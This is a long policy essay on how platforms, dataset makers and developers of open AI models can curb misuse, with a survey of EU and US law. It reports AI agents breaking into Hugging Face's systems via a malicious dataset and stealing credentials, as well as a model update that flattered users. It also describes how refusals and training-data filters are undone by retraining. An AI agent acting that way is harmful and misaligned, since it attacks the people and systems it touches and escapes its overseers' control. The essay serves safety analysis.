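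This was an easy case in some ways. Kilcher had presented the model in a video subtitled "This is the Worst AI Ever", so nobody had to test it to find out what was wrong with it. Hugging Face was also small enough for its chief executive to debate a single upload in public. But the staff could do nothing about copies that people had already downloaded. Two months later the company published a content policy with clear rules for comments, but it only asked for feedback on how to treat models. It added rules for models in June 2023.

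### Where banned models go

The best measurements of how models survive a ban come from studies of image generators. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight platforms for downloadable image models whose makers advertise them for something the platforms prohibit or restrict. They call these models "Monets".

Wang and colleagues sorted the rules of seven platforms into ten categories and chose 99 search terms. The eighth platform, CivArchive, publishes no rules. They found 42,906 candidate models with these searches, then used GPT-5 to review the models' descriptions and sample pictures. This left 28,948 text-to-image models, of which 23,947 were advertised for a harmful purpose. GPT-5 was 90% accurate on a random sample of 500 classifications checked against the judgement of two human experts.

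The total counts every version and copy separately, and "harmful" is defined broadly. About 76% of the models were for sexual or nude images, 38% infringed intellectual property, for instance by copying cartoon characters, and some did both. The models included 935 that imitated real people and 1,105 that involved minors in sexual contexts. None of this is catastrophic risk as defined here, but a language model that helps with weapons could spread through the same channels.

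Hugging Face may host more of these models than its search results show. Searches found 621 there and 10,678 on Civitai, a platform for image models, but they could find only models whose descriptions contained the right words. CivArchive lists 8,318 of the models. It is mostly a catalogue of files stored elsewhere, and it keeps its archived copies mainly on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 942 Hugging Face repositories (project folders), which belonged to only 424 accounts. Of these repositories, 62% had no model card (description page) and another 18% had an empty one, so neither a search nor a casual visit would reveal what was in them.

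CivArchive's catalogue included 997 models (12% of the total) that Civitai had already banned but that people could still get. When Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, its users or CivArchive's responded, and nearly four-fifths of the harmful models that CivArchive added that month appeared there the next day.

Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms share the hashes of banned files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so exact copies have the same hash. Two of the Hugging Face repositories contained an identical set of 9,982 files, which this method would catch easily. But changing a single number in a file changes its hash. At least 211 of the harmful models were made by merging, which combines the weights of existing models. A merged model can keep the abilities of a banned one without matching its hash.

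They also recommend screening training datasets and tracing payments. A network of 668 models shared an order form with prices and a list of 914 completed commissions, so closing one account might disrupt hundreds of models. They also want companies that run models to add their own safety filters, because developers can't be relied on to include them. Only 45 of the study's 1,141 complete models (its other models were small add-ons) came with the standard filter, and eight of those included instructions for turning it off. Runware, a company that runs image models for paying customers, offered 3,928 of the models in the study. Unlike a platform that only stores files, such a company can refuse individual requests as well as whole models.

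Language models without refusals are much easier to find than the files in those unlabelled repositories. CBS News found that a search for "abliterated" brings up thousands of them. Hugging Face's staff could do the same search, so the company evidently allows these models. It may have good reasons, since some users are researchers or security workers whose legitimate questions other models refuse. If it banned the word, uploaders would use another, as makers of image models already do when they write "P_or_n", but newcomers would have more trouble finding the models.

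### Who is put off by a removal?

A ban can still reduce harm without destroying every copy. Suppose 10,000 people would download a certain model from Hugging Face, of whom 9,900 are merely curious and 100 are determined to misuse it. After a ban, 90% of the curious people give up, but only 5% of the determined ones do:

| Group | Downloads before the ban | Downloads after the ban |
|---|---|---|
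| Curious | 9,900 | 990 |
| Determined | 100 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,085 |

The ban cuts downloads by 89%. That might be a great success against fake sexual images, because even someone who makes them on a whim hurts a real person, so each user who gives up may mean one fewer victim. But if the danger is that a determined user will build a weapon, the ban reduces it by only a twentieth.

These percentages are invented, and *Monet* does not measure how many users a model loses after a ban. The assumption that dangerous people are persistent may also be too pessimistic. Many would-be terrorists have been incompetent, and some might give up if they had to find a private copy and install it without instructions. They would also risk downloading a fake or malware. A platform that removes a dangerous model early can at least make attacks by such people less likely and give defenders some time.

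Removing a model early is much better than removing it late, because the platform can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. Checking the strongest models before listing them would therefore do more than responding faster to complaints.

### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face investigated what OpenAI's agents had done inside its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset. The platform processes uploaded datasets automatically, and this one exploited two flaws to run code on a company machine. The agents then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. They gained access to some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had changed any public models or datasets. If they had, the platform could have delivered altered files to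 very many users.

The agents left a record of more than 17,000 actions. Commercial models refused to help analyse it because the requests were full of real attack commands, so the staff ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. Delangue told Forlini that the company had probably caught the attack before the humans behind it became involved (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). OpenAI published its statement about the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

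Delangue argued that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that American models should not be restricted on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. In its more cautious disclosure, Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

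That caution was right. The incident is good evidence that filters can misclassify a defender as an attacker, and that an open-weight model can be very useful when they do. But a closed provider could reduce the problem by verifying security teams and giving them a less restrictive version, while still monitoring how they use it. Open weights would still have the advantage of keeping Hugging Face's data in-house, though smaller companies may struggle to use that advantage. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), far too many for an ordinary office computer.

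The incident also doesn't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall, because it is a single case, and the defender had unusual expertise and plenty of hardware. Stricter rules for uploaded models would not have prevented it, because the attacking models were OpenAI's own and nobody had downloaded them from a platform.

### What Nvidia's purchase changes

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year. At that price, Nvidia is evidently paying for more than Hugging Face's current revenue.

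The sale is not yet complete. American competition officials have asked whether it would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI", Reuters reported in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They are also examining how Nvidia could use the platform to harm rivals, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* Such inquiries don't always lead to a lawsuit, and Nvidia still expects the sale to go ahead.

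Nvidia makes most of its money from processors, so it benefits when more people run and retrain models, whatever they use them for. That gives it a reason to keep downloads easy and avoid access restrictions that would put users off. Hugging Face already had a commercial interest in hosting as much as possible, but its investors in 2023 included Google, Amazon and the rival chipmakers AMD and Intel, and no single chipmaker owned it.

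Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to different models, clouds and computing systems. The promise should reassure competitors, but it could make moderation more awkward. If Hugging Face removed a dangerous model that ran best on AMD's chips, AMD could accuse Nvidia of using safety as an excuse to hurt a competitor. Nvidia could answer such complaints more convincingly if Hugging Face published its tests and applied them equally to Nvidia's own models.

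Gorwa and Veale observe that platforms have mostly improved their moderation under pressure from lawmakers, advertisers and other outsiders. Nvidia has more to lose from a scandal than Hugging Face has on its own, and far more money to prevent one. Thoroughly testing every near-frontier model would be a heavy expense for a company with $150 million in revenue but a small one for Nvidia.

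## What can makers of datasets, libraries and models hold back, and does it work?

The makers of datasets, libraries and models can act earlier than hosting platforms, which have to deal with models that already exist. Makers can leave out dangerous material, publish later, attach conditions, or not release their work at all.

### Filtering dangerous biology out of the training text

One of the most promising options for datasets is to remove dangerous text before training. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this by removing text related to biological weapons from a large web dataset (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). They reasoned that an attacker would find it much harder to extract knowledge a model had never acquired.

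Their filter could work in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms, such as "pathogen", that are typical of research that could help both medicine and weapons. More than 90% of the documents passed because they contained too few of these terms, and the rest were flagged. A small language model could then read the flagged documents and pick out those really about dangerous subjects. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the final model. For the main part of training, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about one in twelve, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

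They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They tested the models with fairly harmless multiple-choice questions about the biology surrounding bioweapons. Such tests can mislead, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge outside biology.

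Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining on dangerous text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues calculate that an attacker could reverse the filtering of a protein language model with less than $100 of computing (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026).

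Finding suitable text may be harder than paying for the computing. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models using fairly harmless documents from a set of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. Collecting text about real weapons would take more expertise. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents they had filtered out, because an attacker could have used them as a ready-made training set.

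Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing information. In another test, filtered models did well when the question came with a summary of a research paper that contained the answer. Adding a second safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, largely prevented this. But none of the safeguards tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

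O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the text could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for a small model that answers quiz questions, but a much stronger model could compare fifty papers and explain why an experiment failed, which an attacker might not be able to do alone.

Makers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering, but the evidence for it is less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to three billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and did almost no damage elsewhere. However, retraining the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for about $80. The proteins came from a public database, so an attacker would not have to collect them. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight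 Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2, an open model of DNA, could still help to predict how virulent a virus is. The researchers did not have to retrain it, because its internal calculations already contained enough information.

Filtering could become harder to undo if developers also used the documents that a filter removes. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it added one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model.

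The figure for filtering alone is far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The tests differ, and a model can probably learn the style of medical papers long before it can answer questions about them. Glarou and Jaggi took the papers from EleutherAI's own Common Pile. So a supplier can carefully filter one dataset and publish another that can be used to undo the filtering.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

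O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Much of the biology relevant to weapons fits this description. Filtering has worked poorly for general tendencies, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. A model can be abusive without any rare facts, and removing toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Filtering therefore probably does little to prevent loss of control, which depends heavily on how a model tends to behave.

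Hacking knowledge is hard to filter out of training data because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The same report of a software flaw can help someone repair it or exploit it. Finding new flaws also depends on being good at reading code, which a model learns from millions of ordinary programs. Without those programs, the model would lack one of the abilities customers most want. Models also learn by practising on simulated tasks, so a model could become good at breaking into systems without having read much about it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence.

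Filtering doesn't always work in biology either. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to use it on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and that it seems to work better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic within it.

When a dataset maker filters its text, everyone who trains on the dataset gets the safeguard without extra work, including small developers. But a laboratory with its own web crawler can collect the removed papers itself. Filtering a public dataset therefore limits proliferation through smaller developers' models more than it limits acceleration at the frontier.

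### Delaying the release of weights

A developer of an open-weight model can publish a small version first and look for misuse before publishing larger ones. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2 in 2019. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes what other people did while OpenAI held back the largest version.

| 2019 | Who | What they published | What they kept back |
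|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | A small GPT-2 | The larger versions |
| May | University of Washington and Ai2 | Training code and smaller versions of Grover, a model that writes fake news | The largest versions, except for researchers who asked |
| June | Connor Leahy | A blog post about his copy of GPT-2 | The copy |
| August | Nvidia | Code for training Megatron, a model over five times the size of GPT-2 | Megatron's weights |
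| August | Two people from Brown University | Their copy of the largest GPT-2 | Nothing |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 | Nothing |
| November | OpenAI | The largest GPT-2 | Nothing |

Shevlane estimates that somebody with bad intentions could download a model like the largest GPT-2 after about four to seven months. OpenAI waited nine months to release its own, so the last part of its delay achieved little. Still, OpenAI slowed the model's spread without having power over anyone else, even though one researcher estimated that a careful person could reproduce it for under $10,000.

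Several companies followed OpenAI voluntarily. Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated, but complied out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. Shevlane thinks restraint was easier for companies than for universities because company managers can stop a publication.

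Another supplier, Google, helped to defeat the delay. Its cloud-computing team gave the pair from Brown $500,000 worth of free processor time, much of which they say they wasted. One of them said that Google wanted to show researchers how easily they could train large models on its chips, and that the team asked only that the pair release the model quietly.

Today's best models cost far more to copy, so students can no longer undermine a decision to hold one back, but rival companies can. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

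Delay is still useful because a developer can't correct an open-weight model once it is released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, which was downloaded over three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer that first offers a model through its own service, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, can discover such a fault while it can still withdraw the model.

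Giving the weights only to approved researchers is riskier, because one careless recipient can leak them. The lead developer of Grover, for example, checked applicants by searching for their names on Google. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes.

Tests before a release reduce risk only if a bad result would stop the release. A developer can make this credible by announcing in advance which result would stop the release and letting outsiders check. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

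### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Developers who publish weights can forbid people to use them for weapons or cyberattacks, but most don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable uses, while 61.4% had a permissive licence such as Apache or MIT, which lets people do almost anything with the model.

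Some developers have a usage policy but release their models under permissive licences that contradict it. Alibaba does this with its Qwen models, which made up nearly a fifth of the sample, and their model cards don't mention the policy. Chae and colleagues think the licence will often prevail in such a conflict. When Salesforce published CTRL in 2019, it asked users not to promote violence or environmental destruction with it, and conceded that the request "has no legal force".

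Building the restrictions into the licence itself, as Meta does with Llama, gives them a better legal basis. There are still several ways they can fail:

- A licence of this kind normally relies on copyright, which requires a human author. Courts have not settled whether model weights have one.
- A developer could instead argue that the user broke a contract, but American courts are often sceptical of terms that sit behind a link and that nobody had to accept.
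- The developer has to find out about the misuse, and it can't see what people do on their own computers.

A developer can deal with the second problem by making people accept the terms before they download the model. The third problem is the most serious for catastrophic risk. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Llama even though its licence forbids military use, and a terrorist has even less reason to worry about a lawsuit.

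Licences can still influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. They also give a hosting platform a clear reason to remove a model. The makers of a dataset could forbid its use in training frontier models, and leading laboratories might be more inclined than criminals to obey. But Anthropic's downloads of pirated books show that a laboratory may take legal risks to get data, and the dataset's makers might never learn that a closed model had been trained on their work.

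### Can a library's maintainers hold anything back?

A training library contains no dangerous facts for its maintainers to delete. O'Brien and colleagues used EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness to check that filtering had not damaged their models, and a company can use the same program to see whether its new model beats a competitor's. Similarly, code that divides a calculation among many processors works equally well for training a safer model or a more dangerous one.

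Library maintainers could keep features for very large training runs private. Independent safety researchers would lose little, since few of them have thousands of processors. Nvidia did roughly the opposite in 2019, when it published Megatron's training code but kept the weights private. One of the pair from Brown told Shevlane that a high-school student with this code and enough money could train such a model.

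Withholding code achieves little if other people can easily write it. In 2019 Microsoft published a chatbot trained on conversations from Reddit but left out a small piece of code needed to generate replies. Other people wrote versions that worked just as well, and one of the chatbot's developers linked to them on the project's page. Code for very large training runs is harder to replace, but the leading laboratories have the staff to write their own. Keeping it private would mainly slow companies that trail them.

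Maintainers can more easily refuse to add features that mostly serve misuse, such as a simple command for removing a model's refusals. Honest users would lose little. This wouldn't stop anybody determined, since tools such as Heretic already remove refusals, but maintainers need not include such a command in the standard software.

### Keeping a discovery private

Leahy built a copy of GPT-2 and was talked out of publishing it. He had spent around 200 hours on the project, using about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google, and had announced that he would publish the model unless somebody changed his mind. Jack Clark of OpenAI explained how people might misuse it, which did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely, then told him that this model hardly mattered, but that it did matter whether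 AI researchers got used to taking their time with work that might be dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once because he didn't want to become famous as the first person to break that norm.

Leahy's decision had almost no direct effect, because his copy turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's model and the pair from Brown published a better one about two months later. The decision may have helped the norm a little, though Leahy co-founded EleutherAI the next year.

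He says that EleutherAI later kept at least two discoveries private. One was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. This often improves the answer considerably, and later reasoning models build on the same idea. EleutherAI eventually published it, and Google researchers made it famous with a paper in January 2022. EleutherAI was only 18 months old by then, so keeping the idea private can't have delayed anyone by more than that. The delay was probably much shorter, because the idea is simple enough for others to find by experimenting. Outsiders can't easily check Leahy's account, and the same problem arises whenever secrecy succeeds.

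At Conjecture, Leahy turned this habit into a written policy for deciding which findings are too dangerous to share. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers findings that would bring forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most tasks. Staff mark every project as secret, shared only with selected individuals; private, shared only with selected groups; or public. Under Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, each secret or private project has a document listing who knows about it, and one coordinator has access to everything.

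Such a policy is needed because research on making models safer can accidentally reveal how to make them stronger. Leahy expected to publish most of Conjecture's work eventually, and compared the policy to wearing a seat belt. Conjecture made the policy public so that others could copy it. When outside reviewers assessed Conjecture in 2023, many organisations had praised the idea, but none had publicly committed to a similar policy.

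Large laboratories may hold the findings most valuable to withhold. Leahy said he had heard that DeepMind's safety teams wanted to keep secret its work on the best balance between model size and amount of training text, but colleagues who wanted to publish it resisted. If this secondhand account is true, the disagreement concerned one of the two largest improvements in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress. A finding like that can be passed on in a single sentence, so secrecy has to begin before anyone talks about it.

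### What restraint costs

Much of the harm from holding models back falls on outside safety researchers. The lead developer of Grover thought that not releasing such models was the biggest danger, because defenders would have no way to respond when attackers built their own. He was probably too confident in the detector he had made, but researchers do need access to capable models. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. *Deep Ignorance* also depended on openly released resources, including a public web dataset and the design of EleutherAI's Pythia models.

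Restraint also gives more power to whoever decides what to withhold. Companies can use the same review procedures to hold back risky models and to block criticism. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, not to publish a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper was not yet good enough, but many outsiders suspected the company wanted to avoid the subject. Gebru left Google over the dispute.

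If open suppliers stopped publishing altogether, a few closed laboratories would control both the strongest models and most of the evidence about how safe those models are. Conjecture has a smaller version of this problem. Its coordinator is the chief executive, so other employees may not know enough to judge whether the company is adding to the danger. Its 2023 reviewers also complained that they couldn't assess its main research plan because the company had withheld the details.

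Suppliers in other countries can also release what one supplier holds back. An attacker can choose the least protected of several equally capable models, so filtering one hardly helps if another is unfiltered. Filtering helps most when the model is the strongest anyone can download, and only until a rival publishes an equally capable unfiltered model.

Filtering nonetheless has an advantage over delay. If it leaves a model's general ability intact, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*, honest users have little reason to switch to a foreign competitor. A supplier that delays for six months may lose those users and some of its influence over how people use open models. The loss is smaller if the main developers wait together. Coordinating a delay may be more realistic than in 2019, because only a handful of companies can now build an open-weight model near the frontier, and at least one Chinese company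 among them, Z.AI, already releases its models in stages.

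## Which suppliers does the law hold responsible?

Suppliers mostly choose for themselves whether to filter a dataset or delay a release. European and American laws put most of their duties on companies that train very large models. European law also requires hosting platforms to deal with illegal uploads, but neither European nor American law requires much of people who give away datasets and libraries.

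### Free components under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A company that builds one has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and may need information from whoever made the parts. *Article 25* (the European Commission's copy, which includes amendments from July 2026) therefore requires the company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the suppliers will provide.

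The same article exempts anyone who offers tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Under *Recital 103*, components include data as well as software, so the exemption should cover the Common Pile and GPT-NeoX. Makers of free components also don't have to document them, although according to *Recital 89* they should be encouraged to publish model cards and data sheets.

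A supplier loses the exemption if it makes money from the component, for instance by selling technical support for it. Merely putting the component on an open repository doesn't count as making money. EleutherAI and LAION therefore seem to keep the exemption, while a company that sells services for its own free library may lose it.

Even without the exemption, this rule would do little about catastrophic risk, because someone planning a biological attack would not seek approval for a high-risk system. The rule also doesn't apply to uses such as recruitment until December 2027, or to products such as medical devices until August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

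### Open models, until they become too powerful

Publishers of models have more to do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Under the European Commission's copy of *Article 53*, its provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
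- give documentation to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties. The remaining duties help authors who want to know whether a company trained on their books, but they don't require anyone to find out whether the model is dangerous.

The exemption depends on the licence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out licences that allow only research or that require big companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. An open-source provider can still take reasonable precautions without losing the exemption. Its licence can forbid uses that would seriously endanger the public, and it can check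 users' identities. But it would lose the exemption if it collected personal data for marketing.

Open-source providers lose these exemptions if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests, but not by arguing that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe.

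Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. This gives very different results for three well-known open models:

| Model | Approximate training compute in FLOP | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | 6 × 20 billion × 472 billion ≈ 6 × 10²² | Below the usual line for a general-purpose model |
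| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, with no presumption of systemic risk |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose systemic risk |

All three came out before August 2025, so any duties their providers have don't apply until August 2027. But DeepSeek-V3 shows that a very efficient developer can publish a strong model without reaching the threshold. The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but only if someone notices the model first.

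Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model, though a recall would not remove weights that people have already downloaded.

### Who answers for a modified model?

If a developer uploads a model to a platform such as Hugging Face, the developer, not the platform, is the provider. When several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator. The Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so a volunteer project that publishes a large model may have no duties. A company's model can meet this condition even if the company gives it away for free.

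Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission (2025) asks whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

This test misses the modifications that matter most for misuse. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood training on up to 300 million tokens of dangerous text. Updating all of DeepSeek-V3's weights on that much text would take about 1/50,000 of its original training compute, and removing a model's refusals usually takes even less. Someone could therefore turn a very capable model into a willing assistant for attackers and almost certainly stay below the limit.

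The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly increased the systemic risk, since the one-third test is only indicative. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The Commission justifies the test by saying that the original provider can't foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. By the same reasoning, the original provider should foresee smaller modifications, including those that remove refusals. This division of responsibility is sensible because a developer can try the obvious modifications before publishing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act doesn't require the original provider to run such tests, and the modifier has no duties either.

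### What must a hosting platform do?

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) governs services that store what other people upload. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but must act quickly once it knows. It has no general duty to search for such content. It must give people a way to report illegal material, explain removals to the uploader, and tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover (Eurojust, 2024).

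These rules fit the moral view that responsibility depends on control. Hugging Face evidently accepts that the law applies to it. Its content policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, lets users take disputes to an independent body under the Act.

However, the Act covers only illegal content. A general model that is excellent at biology isn't illegal, so a report about it would not normally require the platform to act.

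The law is much stricter about fake sexual images. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban systems that are made to produce them without the subject's consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against this, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply. An open-source licence is no defence, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited ones (*Article 2*, Mishcon de Reya's copy). The ban covers working systems, so it should matter for image-editing tools on Hugging Face Spaces.

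The Commission said it was examining the findings of a research report that alleged Hugging Face gave people access to such tools. It pointed to both Acts (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least about 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to society, which might include dangerous models. Hugging Face has about 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably too small, though the Act also counts visitors without accounts.

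### Compensation for defective software

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI systems.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a carmaker builds a volunteer's faulty library into a car, a driver injured by the fault can sue the carmaker but not the volunteer. Datasets are probably also outside the directive because, according to its recitals, information is not a product.

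A company that publishes weights as part of its business has less protection. A victim would still have to persuade a court that the weights are a product, that they were defective, and that the defect caused the injury. The first and last may be manageable, since the directive doesn't reduce a maker's liability merely because someone else's act also contributed to the harm. It would be harder to show that a criminal's ability to retrain a model makes it defective. A court would have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from something that anyone can modify.

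### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report before releasing a new model above that threshold and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers much the same large companies.

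California's law makes no exception for open weights, since it counts letting other people copy or modify a model as releasing it. It also uses something close to a pre-AI baseline, because a developer can disregard dangerous information only if people can already find it in similar form somewhere other than in another AI model. A company therefore can't excuse its own release by showing that people can already get similar information from GLM or Kimi.

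None of the suppliers on the accusation's usual list seems to qualify. Training GPT-NeoX-20B took about 1/1,700 of the threshold compute, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about 1/30. Supplying datasets or libraries doesn't count, however many frontier models depend on them. Hugging Face would be covered only if it trained a model above the compute threshold itself. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would take it past the revenue limit, because California counts affiliated companies' revenue, but distributing other people's models would still not make it a frontier developer. These laws do reach some suppliers, since Meta, Google and OpenAI publish weights and can easily meet the revenue test, but they apply because of the models these companies train, whether or not the companies share them.

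### The federal government's position

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the US government not to restrict open weights for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models.

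Then Chinese models got better. The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026), an opinion piece, reported that the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models. In their open letter that same month, the technology companies argued against restrictions. Some politicians wanted to help American suppliers instead. Senator Jim Banks asked the administration for incentives to develop open-weight models in the United States, according to GigaLaw's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'*.

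The Open-Source AI Leadership Act belongs to the second group. It would tell the Commerce Department to remove obstacles to using American open models and to study the dangers of foreign ones, including help with biological and nuclear weapons. *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) reports that the bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026. As Evans describes it, the bill puts no safety duties on suppliers. An equally capable American model could pose the same dangers that the department would look for in foreign ones.

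A broader draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have a safety plan and an independent audit every six months. They could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would add no duties for small suppliers, and it would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models, which could displace much of what California and New York have done.

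In late September, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what the US government should do about open weights had received "surprisingly little attention". He wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority.

### Can victims sue a supplier for somebody else's attack?

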